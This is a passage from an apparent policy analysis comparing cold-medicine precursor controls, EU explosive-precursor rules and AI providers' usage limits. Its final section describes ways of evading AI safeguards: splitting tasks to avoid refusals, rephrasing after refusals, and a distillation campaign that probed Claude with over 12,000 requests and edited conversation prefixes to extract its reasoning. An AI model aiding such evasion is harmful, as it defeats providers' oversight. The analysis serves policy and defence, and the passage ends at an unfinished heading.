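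The log also made annual limits practical. No pharmacist could enforce one from a paper book, but a shared database can add up a buyer's purchases over twelve months as easily as over one. Five states introduced annual limits between 2012 and 2014, and Freeman and colleagues give the number of laboratory incidents in each.

| State | Annual limit (grams) | Year introduced | 2011 | 2012 | 2013 | 2014 |
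|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Kentucky | 24 | 2012 | 1,758 | 999 | 476 | 468 |
| Tennessee | 28.8 | 2014 | 2,326 | 1,707 | 1,672 | 961 |
| West Virginia | 48 | 2012 | 92 | 132 | 67 | 16 |
| Oklahoma | 60 | 2012 | 1,006 | 764 | 438 | 209 |
| Indiana | 61.2 | 2013 | 1,437 | 1,698 | 1,796 | 1,471 |

Freeman and colleagues' figures don't really support their conclusion that incidents fell most where the limits were strictest. Between 2012 and 2014, incidents fell by 53 per cent in Kentucky, but by 73 per cent in Oklahoma, where people could buy two and a half times as much as in Kentucky. They fell by 88 per cent in West Virginia, where several pharmacy chains had also stopped stocking ordinary single-ingredient pseudoephedrine. The national total fell by 30 per cent over the same period, so some of the decline in these states would probably have happened anyway.

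There is better evidence that strict limits reduced sales. In the first year or so of the new limits, sales per resident fell by 35 per cent in Kentucky and 30 per cent in Tennessee. Earlier research in Kentucky had found more laboratories in counties that sold more pseudoephedrine, with one extra laboratory for every 13 extra grams sold per 100 residents. That doesn't prove that cutting sales closes laboratories, because a county with many laboratories will sell a lot of their main ingredient. But sales fell by about a third even though the limit still covered several months of treatment, so a good part of the lost sales may never have been for colds.

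An annual limit of 28.8 grams per person would have cut what eight smurfs using their own names could buy from 648 grams to about 230. They would have needed sixteen more people to match what the Tennessee ring obtained. The limit would hardly have affected the ring itself, because each of its false cards had bought only about 9.5 grams, a third of the annual allowance. Tennessee also cut its monthly limit to 5.8 grams in 2014, so the ring would have had to spread each card's purchases over two months.

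Arkansas had tracked pseudoephedrine sales electronically since 2006, but its meth lab incidents more than doubled between 2007 and 2010. In 2011, instead of lowering its purchase limit, the state required pharmacists to decide whether each customer had a legitimate medical need, and most people without an Arkansas identity card needed a prescription. Sales fell from 975,060 in 2009 to 120,435 in 2014, and incidents fell from 671 to 43.

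Smurfs are people who buy small amounts of pseudoephedrine for meth makers. One who has bought nothing all year is within any purchase limit, but may struggle to convince a pharmacist that they have a blocked nose. Some people who really have one may struggle too, and we can't tell from sales figures how many of the customers who no longer buy were ill.

Annual limits also affect people with long-lasting allergies. Kentucky's limit of 24 grams a year is enough for 100 days at the maximum dose. Someone who takes that dose every day from 1 January will run out in the second week of April, as trees are coming into flower, and will need a prescription for the rest of the year.

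## Prescription rules and the shift to methamphetamine made elsewhere

Two states went further than an annual purchase limit and required a prescription for every box of pseudoephedrine, Oregon from July 2006 and Mississippi from July 2010. According to GAO, neither state capped how much a doctor could prescribe.

The rule also means that nobody has an unused allowance to sell, and each smurf first has to convince a doctor that they need the medicine.

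People have argued for years about whether these rules worked, partly because "worked" can mean that people buy less pseudoephedrine, that fewer laboratories operate in the state, or that people use less methamphetamine. The rules can reduce pseudoephedrine sales and close most local laboratories, yet people may use just as much methamphetamine as before if a large supply comes from outside the state.

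### Laboratory incidents in Oregon and Mississippi

Both states had far fewer laboratory incidents after their rules took effect, but so did most of their neighbours. The table shows totals of GAO's state figures.

| Year | Oregon | Washington, California, Idaho and Nevada | Mississippi | Alabama, Arkansas and Louisiana |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2004 | 632 | 2,045 | 561 | 2,342 |
| 2005 | 232 | 1,178 | 359 | 1,374 |
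| 2006 | 67 | 848 | 299 | 751 |
| 2007 | 43 | 594 | 182 | 683 |
| 2008 | 48 | 556 | 440 | 1,087 |
| 2009 | 17 | 404 | 960 | 1,507 |
| 2010 | 21 | 284 | 937 | 1,761 |
| 2011 | 11 | 179 | 321 | 671 |

Oregon moved pseudoephedrine behind the counter in 2005 and began requiring a prescription only in mid-2006. By the end of 2006, nine tenths of the fall between 2004 and 2011 had already happened.

Mississippi's rule took effect when incidents were near their peak, and they fell by about two thirds in the first full year. The combined count in Alabama, Arkansas and Louisiana fell by 62 per cent in the same year, although only Arkansas had just brought in a strict rule of its own. Alabama and Louisiana had recently joined the NPLEx purchase log, which may have helped, and the gap in federal clean-up money probably lowered the reported figures everywhere. Even so, Tennessee, Mississippi's fourth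 neighbour, reported more incidents in 2011 than in 2010.

GAO tried to separate the effect of Oregon's rule from the regional decline by a method called difference-in-differences:

effect = (Oregon after − Oregon before) − (other states after − other states before)

The second bracket stands for what would have happened in Oregon without the rule. GAO applied this formula to laboratory seizures per 100,000 people, using a logarithmic scale so that the result is a percentage change. It adjusted for region, population make-up, distance from Mexico, police numbers, drug arrests and other factors. It estimated that the rule had cut Oregon's seizure rate by 97 per cent.

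That figure is probably much too high. The "before" period includes 2002 to 2004, when Oregon had about 600 incidents a year, so the estimated effect may include part of a fall that came before the rule. Even a comparison of raw counts depends heavily on the starting year. Between 2005 and 2010, incidents fell by 91 per cent in Oregon and 76 per cent in its four neighbours. Between 2006 and 2010, they fell by 69 and 67 per cent.

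GAO warned that Oregon's rate was already low and falling. As a check, it compared Oregon with a weighted blend of other states chosen to resemble it. This comparison also suggested that the rule had reduced incidents, but the blend matched Oregon so poorly in the years before the rule that GAO couldn't say by how much. GAO ran the same test on Washington, Idaho and Nevada as if they had passed the rule and did not find a similar drop.

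Carnevale Associates' *Pseudoephedrine Prescription Laws in Oregon and Mississippi* (2015), a report paid for by the White House drug policy office, called the link between the rules and the decline "spurious". It pointed to the early decline in Oregon and similar declines in neighboring states, and suggested that Mexican traffickers had put local makers out of business with plentiful, competitively priced methamphetamine. These are good reasons to doubt GAO's figure, although Carnevale Associates did no significance tests of its own. The report also argued that methamphetamine remained a serious threat in both states, but a rule can close laboratories without reducing drug use.

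Carnevale Associates also report that earlier researchers had found no significant effect in Oregon but a significant one in Mississippi. That fits the timing, since Mississippi had many more laboratories left to close. In 2014, Mississippi reported two incidents and Oregon reported seven.

Missouri allows a closer comparison, because 63 of its cities and counties passed prescription rules while the rest of the state did not. Between 2010 and 2011, incidents fell by nearly half in the south-east, where most of these places are, but rose by nearly 7 per cent across Missouri as a whole. Missouri also had its own clean-up programme, so the gap in federal money should have mattered less there. The comparison covers only one year, and some makers may have moved to the next county. Still, together with Mississippi's figures, it suggests that prescription rules closed laboratories where purchase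 limits had not.

### Buyers who crossed the state line

People got around prescription rules mainly by shopping in states that didn't have one. Between October 2011 and August 2012, customers with Oregon identity cards made more than 30,000 purchases in neighbouring states. Customers with Mississippi cards made more than 172,000 purchases in Alabama, Louisiana and Tennessee from when each state joined NPLEx until July 2012. For comparison, pharmacies in Mississippi supplied about 191,000 units in 2011.

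Many of these travellers presumably had colds, but whenever investigators in Oregon could trace a laboratory's pseudoephedrine, it had come from another state. Smurfing groups from Mississippi also turned to pharmacies in neighbouring states. Arkansas's 2011 rule stopped most visitors from buying pseudoephedrine without a prescription, and in 2012 Alabama applied Mississippi's prescription requirement to visiting Mississippians.

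Makers could also have forged prescriptions or gone from doctor to doctor, but this seems to have been harder than buying pseudoephedrine in another state. Officials in Oregon and Mississippi told GAO that they knew of no such case from their laboratory investigations. A task force in Missouri had found prescribed pseudoephedrine in at least three incidents, but no evidence of forgery or improper prescribing.

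### The cost to patients

Mississippians bought less pseudoephedrine under the prescription rule. They obtained about 749,000 units in 2009, 480,000 in 2010 and 191,000 in 2011, a drop of three quarters in two years. These figures exclude over-the-counter sales at Walmart.

If most of the missing buyers had been ill, we might expect them to have switched to phenylephrine, the decongestant in medicines sold on open shelves, but its sales fell by about 4 per cent over the same two years. Perhaps many of the missing buyers had been supplying methamphetamine makers. But patients may also have gone without medicine or thought that phenylephrine didn't work. Manufacturers had also recalled several phenylephrine products, so we can't tell from the sales figures who the missing buyers were.

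A patient who needed a prescription might have to pay for an appointment and take time off work, though some doctors prescribed by telephone. People without insurance probably paid the most. Pharmacy boards in both states told GAO that they had received few or no complaints, and doctors' associations reported no great increase in work. But nobody had surveyed patients since the rules began, and patients don't usually report this kind of inconvenience to a pharmacy board.

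### Small batches at home and large producers in Mexico

Methamphetamine makers had been changing their sources for years before the states restricted cold medicine. *Are Supply-Side Drug Control Efforts Effective?* (Dobkin, Nicosia and Weinberg, 2013) describes these changes. A 1988 federal law regulated precursors sold as bulk powder but not as finished medicines. Later laws covered tablets but exempted blister packs. Makers repeatedly switched to products that were still unregulated, and many American laboratories came to rely on ordinary cold medicine.

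When the states restricted that too, some people began to make the drug in small batches, which need less medicine. *The influence of transformations in supply on methamphetamine initiation* (Mars, Ondocsin and colleagues, 2024) describes how small-scale production spread into rural areas after the United States and Mexico tightened their controls. The yield and quality were poor, and producers in Mexico soon outpaced the small-scale producers.

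Mexico restricted pseudoephedrine from 2005 and banned it in 2008. Large producers there turned to a route known as P2P, which doesn't need pseudoephedrine. By 2010, according to Mars and colleagues, most of the methamphetamine available in the United States was made this way. American makers hardly used the route. GAO counted only 26 P2P laboratories among those police seized in the United States from 2008 to 2011, or about one in 2,000.

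The purchase log and the prescription rule therefore covered an ingredient that was no longer used to make most of the methamphetamine supply. Similarly, a user refused by one AI provider can turn to another provider's model.

The new supply was not clearly worse for buyers. In 2013 GAO still described P2P methamphetamine as typically half as potent as the kind made from pseudoephedrine. But Mars and colleagues report that methamphetamine seized in the United States had been more than 90 per cent pure since 2011, with historically high potency, and they describe the imported drug as cheap. The number of seized samples rose by 75 per cent between 2014 and 2019.

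Oregon shows that local laboratories can close with little effect on the availability of methamphetamine. Laboratory incidents in the state fell from 21 in 2010 to 7 in 2014, while annual methamphetamine seizures by its drug task forces rose from 157 pounds to 578. Seizures depend on police effort as well as supply, but nearly 90 per cent of the officers surveyed in 2014 also called the drug "highly available".

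### The repeal of both rules

Both states repealed their prescription rules in 2021, effective 1 January 2022. LegiScan's *MS SB2119* (2021) records votes of 42 to 4 in Mississippi's Senate and 117 to 3 in its House. Oregon's House voted 54 to 4 and its Senate 27 to 2.

Bill Post, who managed the repeal bill in the Oregon House, said of the prescription rule, "It worked. Meth labs went way down to almost nothing" (Hermiston Herald, *Bill erasing requirement for pseudoephedrine prescription passes House*, 2021). The newspaper explained that production had since moved to Mexico, while the rule still made common medicines harder to get.

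Mississippi's reasons were similar. The Associated Press (2021) reported that drug agents were seeing more methamphetamine smuggled from abroad, and that some consumers had found the non-prescription decongestants too weak. State senator Joey Fillingane also noted that most other states had already eased their rules.

Both states replaced the prescription requirement with a purchase limit and the NPLEx log. Oregon adopted the federal limits, a change that the Consumer Healthcare Products Association (2021), the manufacturers' trade group, called a "major victory for consumers". The Mississippi Legislature's *Senate Bill No. 2119* (2021) set a lower limit of 7.2 grams in 30 days, which is exactly what a patient on the maximum dose needs. Mississippi's new law was due to expire in 2024, but the state made it permanent in 2023.

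### Whether people used less methamphetamine

A precursor control can reduce drug use, at least for a while. In mid-1995 the US government disrupted the supply of methamphetamine precursors by acting against major suppliers. Dobkin and Nicosia (2009), in *The War on Drugs*, found that the price of methamphetamine tripled and its purity fell from 90 per cent to 20 per cent. Amphetamine-related hospital admissions fell by 50 per cent, and admissions for treatment by 35 per cent. Methamphetamine use among people arrested fell by 55 per cent.

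This operation didn't have to deal with smurfs. Making ephedrine or pseudoephedrine takes a large industrial plant, so the supply passes through a few companies before it reaches thousands of pharmacies. Drug makers also need more time to replace a wholesaler than to replace a shopper, which they can do in an afternoon.

The market replaced them anyway. Methamphetamine arrests had fallen by half but were close to their old level within 18 months, according to the summary in *The Identification of Precursor Regulation Impact on the Methamphetamine Market* (Petruželka and Barták, 2020).

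The limits on cold medicine had no such effect on drug use. The 36 per cent fall in laboratories that Dobkin, Nicosia and Weinberg estimated meant a fall of only about 25 per cent in domestic production, because the laws mainly closed small laboratories. They found no rise in the quality-adjusted price of methamphetamine, and no change in arrests for possession or sale in the drug category that includes it.

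To measure consumption, Dobkin and colleagues used drug tests of employees and hospital patients, because household surveys are too infrequent and too small to show monthly changes in one state. Neither set of tests showed a significant change. The employee tests ended in April 2006, too soon to follow the last states for a full year, but the hospital records ran to the end of 2007. They concluded that people had found methamphetamine made outside their state. Imports from Mexico were rising at about that time.

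Until 2009, small "kitchen" laboratories in the Czech Republic made methamphetamine with cold medicine from local pharmacies. When the government tightened the rules on sales, makers kept producing the drug there but got the medicine from neighbouring countries. Petruželka and Barták examined monthly arrests and hospital cases from 2004 to 2016. Because the rules had changed in stages, the researchers used a method that finds the dates when an average shifted, rather than choosing a date in advance.

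Petruželka and Barták found no fall in methamphetamine arrests or non-fatal poisonings after the 2009 rules. Both rose in 2013, but the rules probably weren't responsible, because the police made drug markets a priority that year. Arrests of foreigners for methamphetamine offences had already risen around June 2009, from about 3 a month to 8. Petruželka and Barták connect this earlier rise with a shift towards larger, more organised groups that could bring medicine across borders. Its date is uncertain, however, because the police data for 2009 were missing and they had to estimate the whole year. In 2017 the country still had 264 of the 300 methamphetamine laboratories reported in the European Union.

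Evidence from other countries and drugs also favours controls on wholesalers. *Does regulating drug precursors affect illicit drug markets?* (Giommoni, Jepsen and Murray, 2025) reviewed 26 studies of 37 rules and enforcement actions and classed 14 as effective: 5 of the 10 aimed at wholesale trade, 7 of the 25 aimed at retail sales, and both closures of companies that had been diverting chemicals. The numbers are small and mostly from the United States, and the studies measured success in different ways. The effects lasted from a few months to seven years. According to the review, the ineffective controls covered chemicals that makers weren't using, affected only small producers, or failed when suppliers found new sources and routes.

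The clearest effect of the controls on cold medicine was to reduce purchases, and annual limits and prescription rules seem to have reduced them more than the federal limits did. The controls also closed local laboratories, but the national count of laboratories began to rise again after 2007, within about three years of the first state law. In the states that required prescriptions, the count was still very low in 2014, though this was partly because of cheap imported methamphetamine. Closing wholesale suppliers reduced drug use for roughly a year and a half, but there is no good evidence that any of the retail controls reduced it.

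### The benefit of fewer laboratories

Dobkin and colleagues nevertheless regard the retail laws as a success, because methamphetamine laboratories harm people who never take the drug. A laboratory produces five or six pounds of toxic waste for every pound of methamphetamine, and makers often pour the waste down a sink or leave it beside a road. Removing the waste from an ordinary laboratory costs between $2,500 and $10,000. Making the building safe to live in can cost the owner about $50,000 more.

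Laboratories also catch fire and explode. One hospital spent more than $2 million on each of two patients burned this way. Small batches can be especially dangerous because the maker often holds the container close to the body. Purchase limits prevented some harm by closing larger laboratories, but part of that harm may have returned when people turned to smaller ones.

Restrictions on cold medicine may also have reduced crime. *Drugs and Crime in the US*, a preliminary draft by D'Este (2015), estimates that they cut the number of methamphetamine laboratories by 37 per cent, and property and violent crime by 8 to 16 per cent. The crime estimate is hard to reconcile with what happened in 1995, when methamphetamine use fell sharply without a substantial fall in either kind of crime.

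The benefit to children is clearer. Police reported more than 21,000 children affected by laboratories between 2002 and 2011. One county in Missouri ran out of foster families. Tennessee took 1,625 children from homes with laboratories between 2007 and 2011 and spent about $70 million on their foster care. That averages about $9,500 for each of the state's 7,410 laboratory incidents in those years, as much as an expensive clean-up.

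After Mississippi introduced its prescription rule, the number of children the state recorded as endangered by drugs fell by 81 per cent in a year. In Oregon, annual clean-up costs fell from about $580,000 in 2005 to $43,000 in 2011. Some of that decline would have happened without the rule, as it did in Washington. But as of GAO's 2013 report, Oregon had not removed a child from a home with a working laboratory since 2007.

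## Controls on explosive precursors: bans, licences and reports of suspicious purchases

American law lets almost anyone buy a small amount of pseudoephedrine each month. A monthly limit would be much less useful for the chemicals in homemade bombs, because one person's ordinary purchase may be enough for an attack. The European Union (EU) therefore controls these chemicals mainly according to who is buying them and why.

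Governments can't simply ban explosive precursors. Disinfectant, shampoo and nail polish remover contain them at low concentrations, according to the European Commission's *Impact Assessment* (2018), which accompanied a proposal for new EU rules. Farms and factories need stronger versions. The proposal led to the European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2019/1148* (2019), which replaced a 2013 law and has applied since 1 February 2021, according to EU Monitor's *Regulation 2019/1148* (2019).

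### Restricted and reportable chemicals

Members of the public may not buy, import, possess or use a *restricted* precursor, which is a listed substance above a set concentration. Because the threshold applies to concentration, not amount, even one bottle is banned, and splitting an order doesn't get around the rule. The customer's friends also have no unused allowance to pass on, as with the prescription rules in Oregon and Mississippi.

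A country can license members of the public to have some of the substances, up to a second, higher concentration. The licensing authority considers whether the applicant needs the substance, whether a weaker or different product would do, how the applicant will store it, and whether they have a criminal record anywhere in the EU. A licence lasts at most three years. The European Commission's *Legislation on chemicals used in Home Made Explosives* (2025) lists prohibitions in Norway, which also applies the Regulation, and in sixteen EU countries. Eight others, including Ireland, the Netherlands and Sweden, have licences.

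People who need a restricted substance for their work can buy it without a licence if they show the seller what their trade is. Approved-user programmes for AI models are based on a similar idea.

Other precursors are only *reportable*. Anyone can buy them without showing identification, but the seller must report a purchase if it has reasonable grounds to suspect that the buyer wants to make explosives. The same duty covers restricted substances, weaker versions of them, and sales to professionals. The duty has no minimum amount, unlike the American rule on suspected structuring, which starts at $5,000. A European shop must therefore report even the purchase of a single bottle if it is suspicious.

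| Customer | Product | What the seller checks | What the seller records |
|---|---|---|---|
| Member of the public without a licence | Restricted | Sale forbidden | Report if suspicious |
| Member of the public with a licence | Restricted | Identity and licence, at every sale | The amount, on the licence itself |
| Professional | Restricted | Identity, trade and intended use | The customer's answers, for 18 months |
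| Anyone | Reportable, or a weaker version of a restricted substance | Nothing, unless something seems wrong | Report if suspicious |

### One sale from enquiry to report

Suppose Karin sells cleaning and swimming pool supplies in Gothenburg. A man she has never met emails to order a restricted product and says he maintains pools for a living.

Karin has to ask for proof of his identity, the name and address of his business, its tax or registration number if it has one, and the intended use of the product. She then has to decide whether that use fits his trade. She could skip these questions if she had checked his details within the past year and the order was much like his earlier ones.

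The man sends a company number. When Karin telephones him, he can't say how many pools he looks after or what the product does, and he offers to collect it that afternoon and pay in cash. The Regulation names five warning signs:

- The customer is unclear about the intended use.
- They seem unfamiliar with that use or can't plausibly explain it.
- They want quantities, combinations or concentrations that are uncommon for legitimate use.
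- They are unwilling to prove their identity, address or trade.
- They insist on an unusual way of paying, such as a large amount of cash.

Karin doesn't need proof to report the order, and these signs don't provide it, since the man may be new to the job. Once she considers the order suspicious, she has 24 hours to report it to the national contact point, which in Sweden is the police. Each country must keep its contact point open day and night. She gives the man's identity, if she has it, and the details that made her suspicious.

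Karin may refuse the order, but she must report it either way, because the duty covers attempted purchases. The police should therefore hear about this man by the next day, whereas they may never learn of a smurf whom a pharmacy turns away.

If the seller decides that the customer is just bad at his job, she can sell him the product. She keeps his answers for 18 months in case an inspector or the police ask for them.

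Online marketplaces, which connect buyers with other people's shops, must also have procedures for detecting suspicious purchases and must report them. They don't have to verify buyers' identities themselves, but they must help their sellers do so.

### Orders spread over several shops

The man could also place modest orders with five suppliers. The Regulation doesn't set up a shared log like NPLEx, so each supplier would have a record of only one order. Licensed members of the public are easier to track because each seller writes the amount on the licence, where the next seller can read it, but professionals have no equivalent document.

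The contact point can combine reports from different sellers, but it receives reports only of purchases that a seller found suspicious. If all five suppliers thought their own order looked normal, the contact point would receive no reports.

A shop assistant may notice a customer buying several chemicals that few people would need together. If the customer buys each one at a different shop, no assistant sees the combination. Splitting purchases this way is much closer to task decomposition than buying boxes of cold medicine is.

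The European Commission received information that people had tried to obtain precursors at different times, by different methods and in different quantities to avoid being reported. In one attack, the perpetrators had ordered reportable substances online using several addresses.

Still, a seller can spot a suspicious purchase that is well within any plausible limit, such as when a customer buys a single bottle but can't explain what it is for.

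### The evaluation of the 2013 law

The older law let each country choose between a ban, licences and, for three substances, *registration*, under which anyone could buy if the seller recorded the sale and the buyer's name. The European Commission evaluated that law in 2018 and found that shops were selling less to the public. Twelve national authorities, 70 per cent of those that sent in assessments, said availability had clearly fallen. One country reported a third fewer police cases per year involving precursors.

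People across the EU had applied for fewer than 1,000 licences since the law took effect, and the authorities had granted fewer than 500. Some countries granted 86 per cent of applications and others as few as 1 per cent. Authorities often refused an application because a weaker product would be enough. The evaluation treats the low demand as a sign that hobbyists had found substitutes. That is plausible, but some people may not have known they needed a licence or not bothered to get one.

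The evidence on internet sales seems to conflict. A study for the evaluation found almost no restricted substances at the large online retailers it looked at, but warned that its sample was too small to be representative. Elsewhere, the evaluation says such products were easy to buy online. Both could be true if large retailers obeyed the law and smaller ones didn't.

The law also led to more reports of suspicious purchases. In the best-known case, a shop's report helped German police stop a planned attack on a Frankfurt bicycle race in 2015. The suspect had reportedly given a false name, so checking names against a list could have missed him, but someone at the shop found the purchase odd.

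It is hard to say how often this happens. According to the evaluation, accurate figures on suspicious transactions were rarely available. It gives a count for one unnamed country of five million people, which had recorded close to 150 reports of suspicious purchases, thefts and disappearances since the law took effect. Most came from public authorities and the police, although the law was supposed to get sellers to report. The evaluation gives neither a total for the EU nor the share of reports that led to an investigation.

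We therefore can't work out the cost of a useful report. The evaluation's best estimate is that reporting cost businesses €232 million a year, within a range of €96 million to €368 million. Businesses that answered the survey said reporting took about one working day a month. But only 24 of the 273 businesses the researchers approached replied, and few of those were retailers, so the total is little more than a guess.

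Many shops didn't know they were selling precursors. Others couldn't tell who counted as a professional, because the law didn't define the term, and some attackers had obtained restricted substances by falsely claiming to be professionals. A company could buy these substances even if its business had no use for them. Inspections were irregular in some countries, and EU Monitor's *Explanatory Memorandum to COM(2018)209* (2018) mentions reports of criminals looking for precursors in countries with laxer rules.

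The 2019 Regulation addressed several of these problems. It defines a professional user, treats a company without a professional need as a member of the public, applies explicitly to online sellers, and requires shops to tell their staff which products contain precursors. A dishonest customer can still lie about their trade, but must now give details the seller can check.

### Attackers who gave their real names

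The 2019 Regulation also abolished registration, which six countries had used. Registration had worked poorly against attackers who didn't expect to escape. The European Commission wrote that terrorists, especially those planning suicide attacks, had "no problem identifying themselves" when they bought precursors. After attacks, investigators reportedly found many cases in which the attackers had registered purchases at different places under their real names.

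Comparing the separate register entries in time might have revealed a pattern, but most of the six countries had no system for checking the registers, and inspections were sporadic. One country had carried out more than 250 checks, and over a quarter of them found that sellers had broken the registration rules. Speed also mattered because, according to the evaluation, attackers sometimes needed only about two weeks to prepare.

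The Tennessee smurfs used false identity cards so that they could keep buying. An attacker who intends to die does not have that reason to hide their identity, and the threat of punishment afterwards may not deter them. An identity check can still help if it leads the seller to refuse the sale or the police to investigate before the attack.

### The farm business in Norway

On 22 July 2011 Anders Behring Breivik killed 77 people with a car bomb outside government offices in Oslo and a shooting at a youth camp on the island of Utøya. The EU had not yet adopted its first law on explosive precursors, but the case is a useful test of the current law.

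Breivik had set up a farming company and rented a farm. Norway's official inquiry, the 22 July Commission, reported in 2012 that this gave him an ordinary reason to buy fertiliser. He also bought chemicals online.

Under the 2019 Regulation, the fertiliser supplier would have had to ask who he was, what his business was and how he would use the product. He could have given his real name, a registered company and the address of a real farm, and lied only about the use. The Regulation counts part-time farming as a profession, whatever the size of the land, because people with a few fields need fertiliser too. A supplier who knew the farm might have wondered about the order, but the paperwork alone would probably not have stopped him.

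The authorities had a better chance to notice Breivik when he ordered a small amount of a chemical from a shop in Poland. Customs services in several countries were sharing information about trade in precursors, and the order put his name on a list that the Norwegian customs service passed to the Police Security Service, the country's domestic intelligence agency, in December 2010. The agency did not follow up the tip before the attack.

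The inquiry concluded that the agency could have become aware of Breivik with better working methods and a broader focus, but found no grounds to say that it could have prevented the attack. An officer who looked into the order would have found a man with a farm and no serious criminal record, and might well have taken no further action.

No sensible purchase limit would have flagged such a small order. The customs service picked it out anyway, but the failure came later, when somebody had to investigate. Lowering the amount that triggers a report would have put more names on the list without helping.

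Norway later adopted stricter rules than the EU's 2013 law required. According to the European Commission, Norway barred companies without a professional need from buying restricted precursors and made sellers register sales to professionals. Registration would have recorded Breivik's company as a customer, but that would have helped only if an official read the entry and had a reason to question the purchase.

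### Unfinished rules in the United States

The United States has no general law like the EU's for retail sales of explosive precursors. In 2018 the National Academies, which advise the US government on science, published *Reducing the Threat of Improvised Explosive Device Attacks by Restricting Access to Explosive Precursors*. The report compared possible controls on retail sales, including bans, licences, purchase registers and voluntary measures by shops. It favoured strategies covering several chemicals at once over controls on a single one. It also called for the Department of Homeland Security to analyse specific proposals more rigorously, and for the federal government to give more support to voluntary measures in the meantime.

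In 2007 Congress told the Department of Homeland Security to regulate sales of ammonium nitrate, a common fertiliser, by registering buyers and sellers. The department proposed a rule in 2011 but still hadn't completed it a decade later.

Retail controls are less effective if people can steal the chemicals that shops would refuse to sell them. A separate federal programme required high-risk chemical plants to protect dangerous substances against theft and attack, but Congress let its legal authority expire on 28 July 2023. That ended the programme's compulsory inspections and its checks of plant workers against the terrorist watch list.

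### New substances and the present review

Precursor controls can also lead attackers to change what they buy, as restrictions on cold medicine did with methamphetamine producers. According to the European Commission, by 2018 terrorists were developing new methods at least partly to get round the existing controls. In one attack, the perpetrators had used only substances that the 2013 law did not restrict.

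Restricting a substance was slow because it required new legislation, which usually took more than a year, although the Commission could add a substance to the reportable list by itself. Under the 2019 Regulation, the Commission can use a faster procedure in emergencies to change the concentration limits or make more substances reportable. Adding a substance to the restricted list across the EU still takes new legislation, but a single country can restrict it sooner if it has reasonable grounds.

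Displacement may be less complete with explosives than it was with methamphetamine, whose new supply bypassed American pharmacies. A bomb maker who switches to a reportable substance still has to buy it from a seller who is supposed to watch for suspicious customers. That helps only if the substance is on the list and the seller knows it is listed.

The EU is reviewing the Regulation. A public consultation from 31 March to 23 June 2025 covered how effective the rules were, how serious the threat from alternative precursors was, and how to control them, according to the European Commission's *Marketing and use of explosives precursors*. In its counter-terrorism agenda of February 2026, the Commission said that the review was still under way and that extremists still showed interest in homemade explosives.

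This evaluation should have better figures than the last one, because in June 2020 the European Commission adopted a programme that sets out which data to collect on the Regulation's results and how often.

### Whether the controls prevented attacks

Attacks involving explosive precursors, and deaths from attacks with explosives, rose significantly after 2013. This doesn't show that the controls failed, because the first law applied only from September 2014, some countries were slow to implement it, and the terrorist threat in Europe was changing for other reasons. There might have been more attacks without the law.

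The death toll is also a poor measure. The evaluation counts at least 195 deaths in attacks involving homemade explosives between November 2015 and May 2017, but lists only four attacks in that period. Most of the people who died in the worst of them, in Paris, were shot, so even a perfect control on chemicals would not have saved them.

A fall in attacks would be hard to interpret too. Suppose a country has an average of two bombings a year, each independent of the others, so that we expect six in three years. It then passes a law that has no effect at all. The chance of three or fewer bombings in the next three years is

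P(X ≤ 3) = e⁻⁶ × (1 + 6 + 6²/2 + 6³/6) ≈ 0.15

So there is about a 15 per cent chance that the useless law will appear to have cut bombings by half or more. If the law does halve the rate, there is still about an 8 per cent chance of six or more bombings, which would make it look useless. Real attacks are even harder to analyse because they come in clusters. One network carried out the Paris attacks and the Brussels bombings four months later, so arresting a few people at the right moment could have changed the figures more than any law on chemicals.

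Researchers who studied pseudoephedrine controls could compare thousands of laboratory incidents across states and months, and they still disagreed about the effect of the rules. There are far fewer bombings to study, and some of the important details are secret. The European Commission said it couldn't publish detailed information on attacks because this might expose weaknesses or harm investigations. It therefore based its assessment mostly on the opinions of officials and businesses.

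Foiled plots provide more direct evidence. The Frankfurt report shows that a shop can help stop an attack, though the police might have found the suspect some other way. Nobody can count the people who gave up because they couldn't buy what they wanted.

Official descriptions can overstate what this evidence shows. A 2023 report, reproduced by EU Monitor, says that the Regulation "prevents terrorists or criminals from acquiring explosives precursors". It then lists five attacks with homemade explosives, all before the Regulation applied.

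A control on rare attacks may still be worth having if it is cheap enough. EU Monitor's copy of the 2018 proposal estimates that the new rules would cost businesses an extra €24 million to €83 million a year and public authorities €8 million to €18 million. The total is between €32 million and about €100 million a year, before savings from simpler rules. National authorities put the cost of one recent bombing at more than €100 million. To pay for themselves, the new rules would have to prevent about one such attack a year at the highest estimate, or about one every three years at the lowest. A government could prevent that many attacks and still be unable to prove it from the number that occur.

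## Limits on how much one AI account can use

An AI provider can start by stopping each account once it has used a set amount, much like the American limit on cold medicine. This is simpler than the EU's rules on restricted precursors, which require a shop to find out who is buying and why, because one bottle can be enough for an attack. The AI provider doesn't have to judge the customer, and it already has most of the usage figures because it needs them for billing.

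### What a provider can count

| What the provider counts | What a high count may mean | Misuse the count would miss |
|---|---|---|
| Requests per minute | Software is sending the requests | A person typing questions |
| Tokens per day or month | Long documents, or many of them | A few short answers |
| Money spent | A large customer | A small job |
| Requests in a sensitive subject | Work in that subject, lawful or not | Pieces that seem to belong to another subject |
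| New attempts after a refusal | A search for wording that gets through | Pieces that the model never refuses |

A provider has to decide what each request is about before it can count requests in a sensitive subject, and the limit then mainly affects people who work in that subject. A cap on everyone's questions about viruses, for example, would mostly stop virologists. In 2026 Anthropic searched 30 days of activity linked to institutions of adversarial states and found about 35 research efforts. Most were ordinary civilian science, even though Anthropic already had a reason to watch these users.

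Refusals are a better clue, since few people with an innocent question rephrase it fifty times. One company that wanted to copy Claude's reasoning sent more than 12,000 test requests, each trying a different technique. Most failed, but the company then used the successful techniques in a larger campaign. If Anthropic had suspended every account at its twentieth refusal, the company would have needed about 600 accounts for the test. That many would be hard for one person to get, but some of these companies had thousands. Counting refusals also does little against task decomposition, because people split tasks to avoid being refused.

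### What the present limits are for

Usage limits seem to have more to do with capacity and price than with safety. Anthropic's *Detecting and preventing distillation attacks* (2026) describes thousands of fraudulent accounts and lists the company's countermeasures, which include better detection and stricter checks on some kinds of new account but not lower usage limits. On the same web page, Anthropic announces higher limits for Claude and a deal with SpaceX for more computing capacity. Security Arsenal, a security company, argues that providers designed their rate limits for billing, not to prevent abuse.

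Anthropic has one safety rule that depends on the account. Since it released a model called Fable 5.1, new API accounts have not been able to edit the parts of a conversation that come before Claude's reasoning. People trying to copy Claude used to make these edits to get it to reveal that reasoning. But the rule doesn't change how many requests a new account can send.

*China-Based Artificial Intelligence Companies Conducting Industrial-Scale Distillation Campaigns* (2026), by the American security agencies NSA, CISA and FBI, advises providers to watch for new accounts that immediately use the maximum allowed, subscriptions with unusually heavy use for their price, and traffic on the scale of a large business. These are warning signs, so an account that showed them would attract attention but wouldn't necessarily lose access.

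### The price of another account

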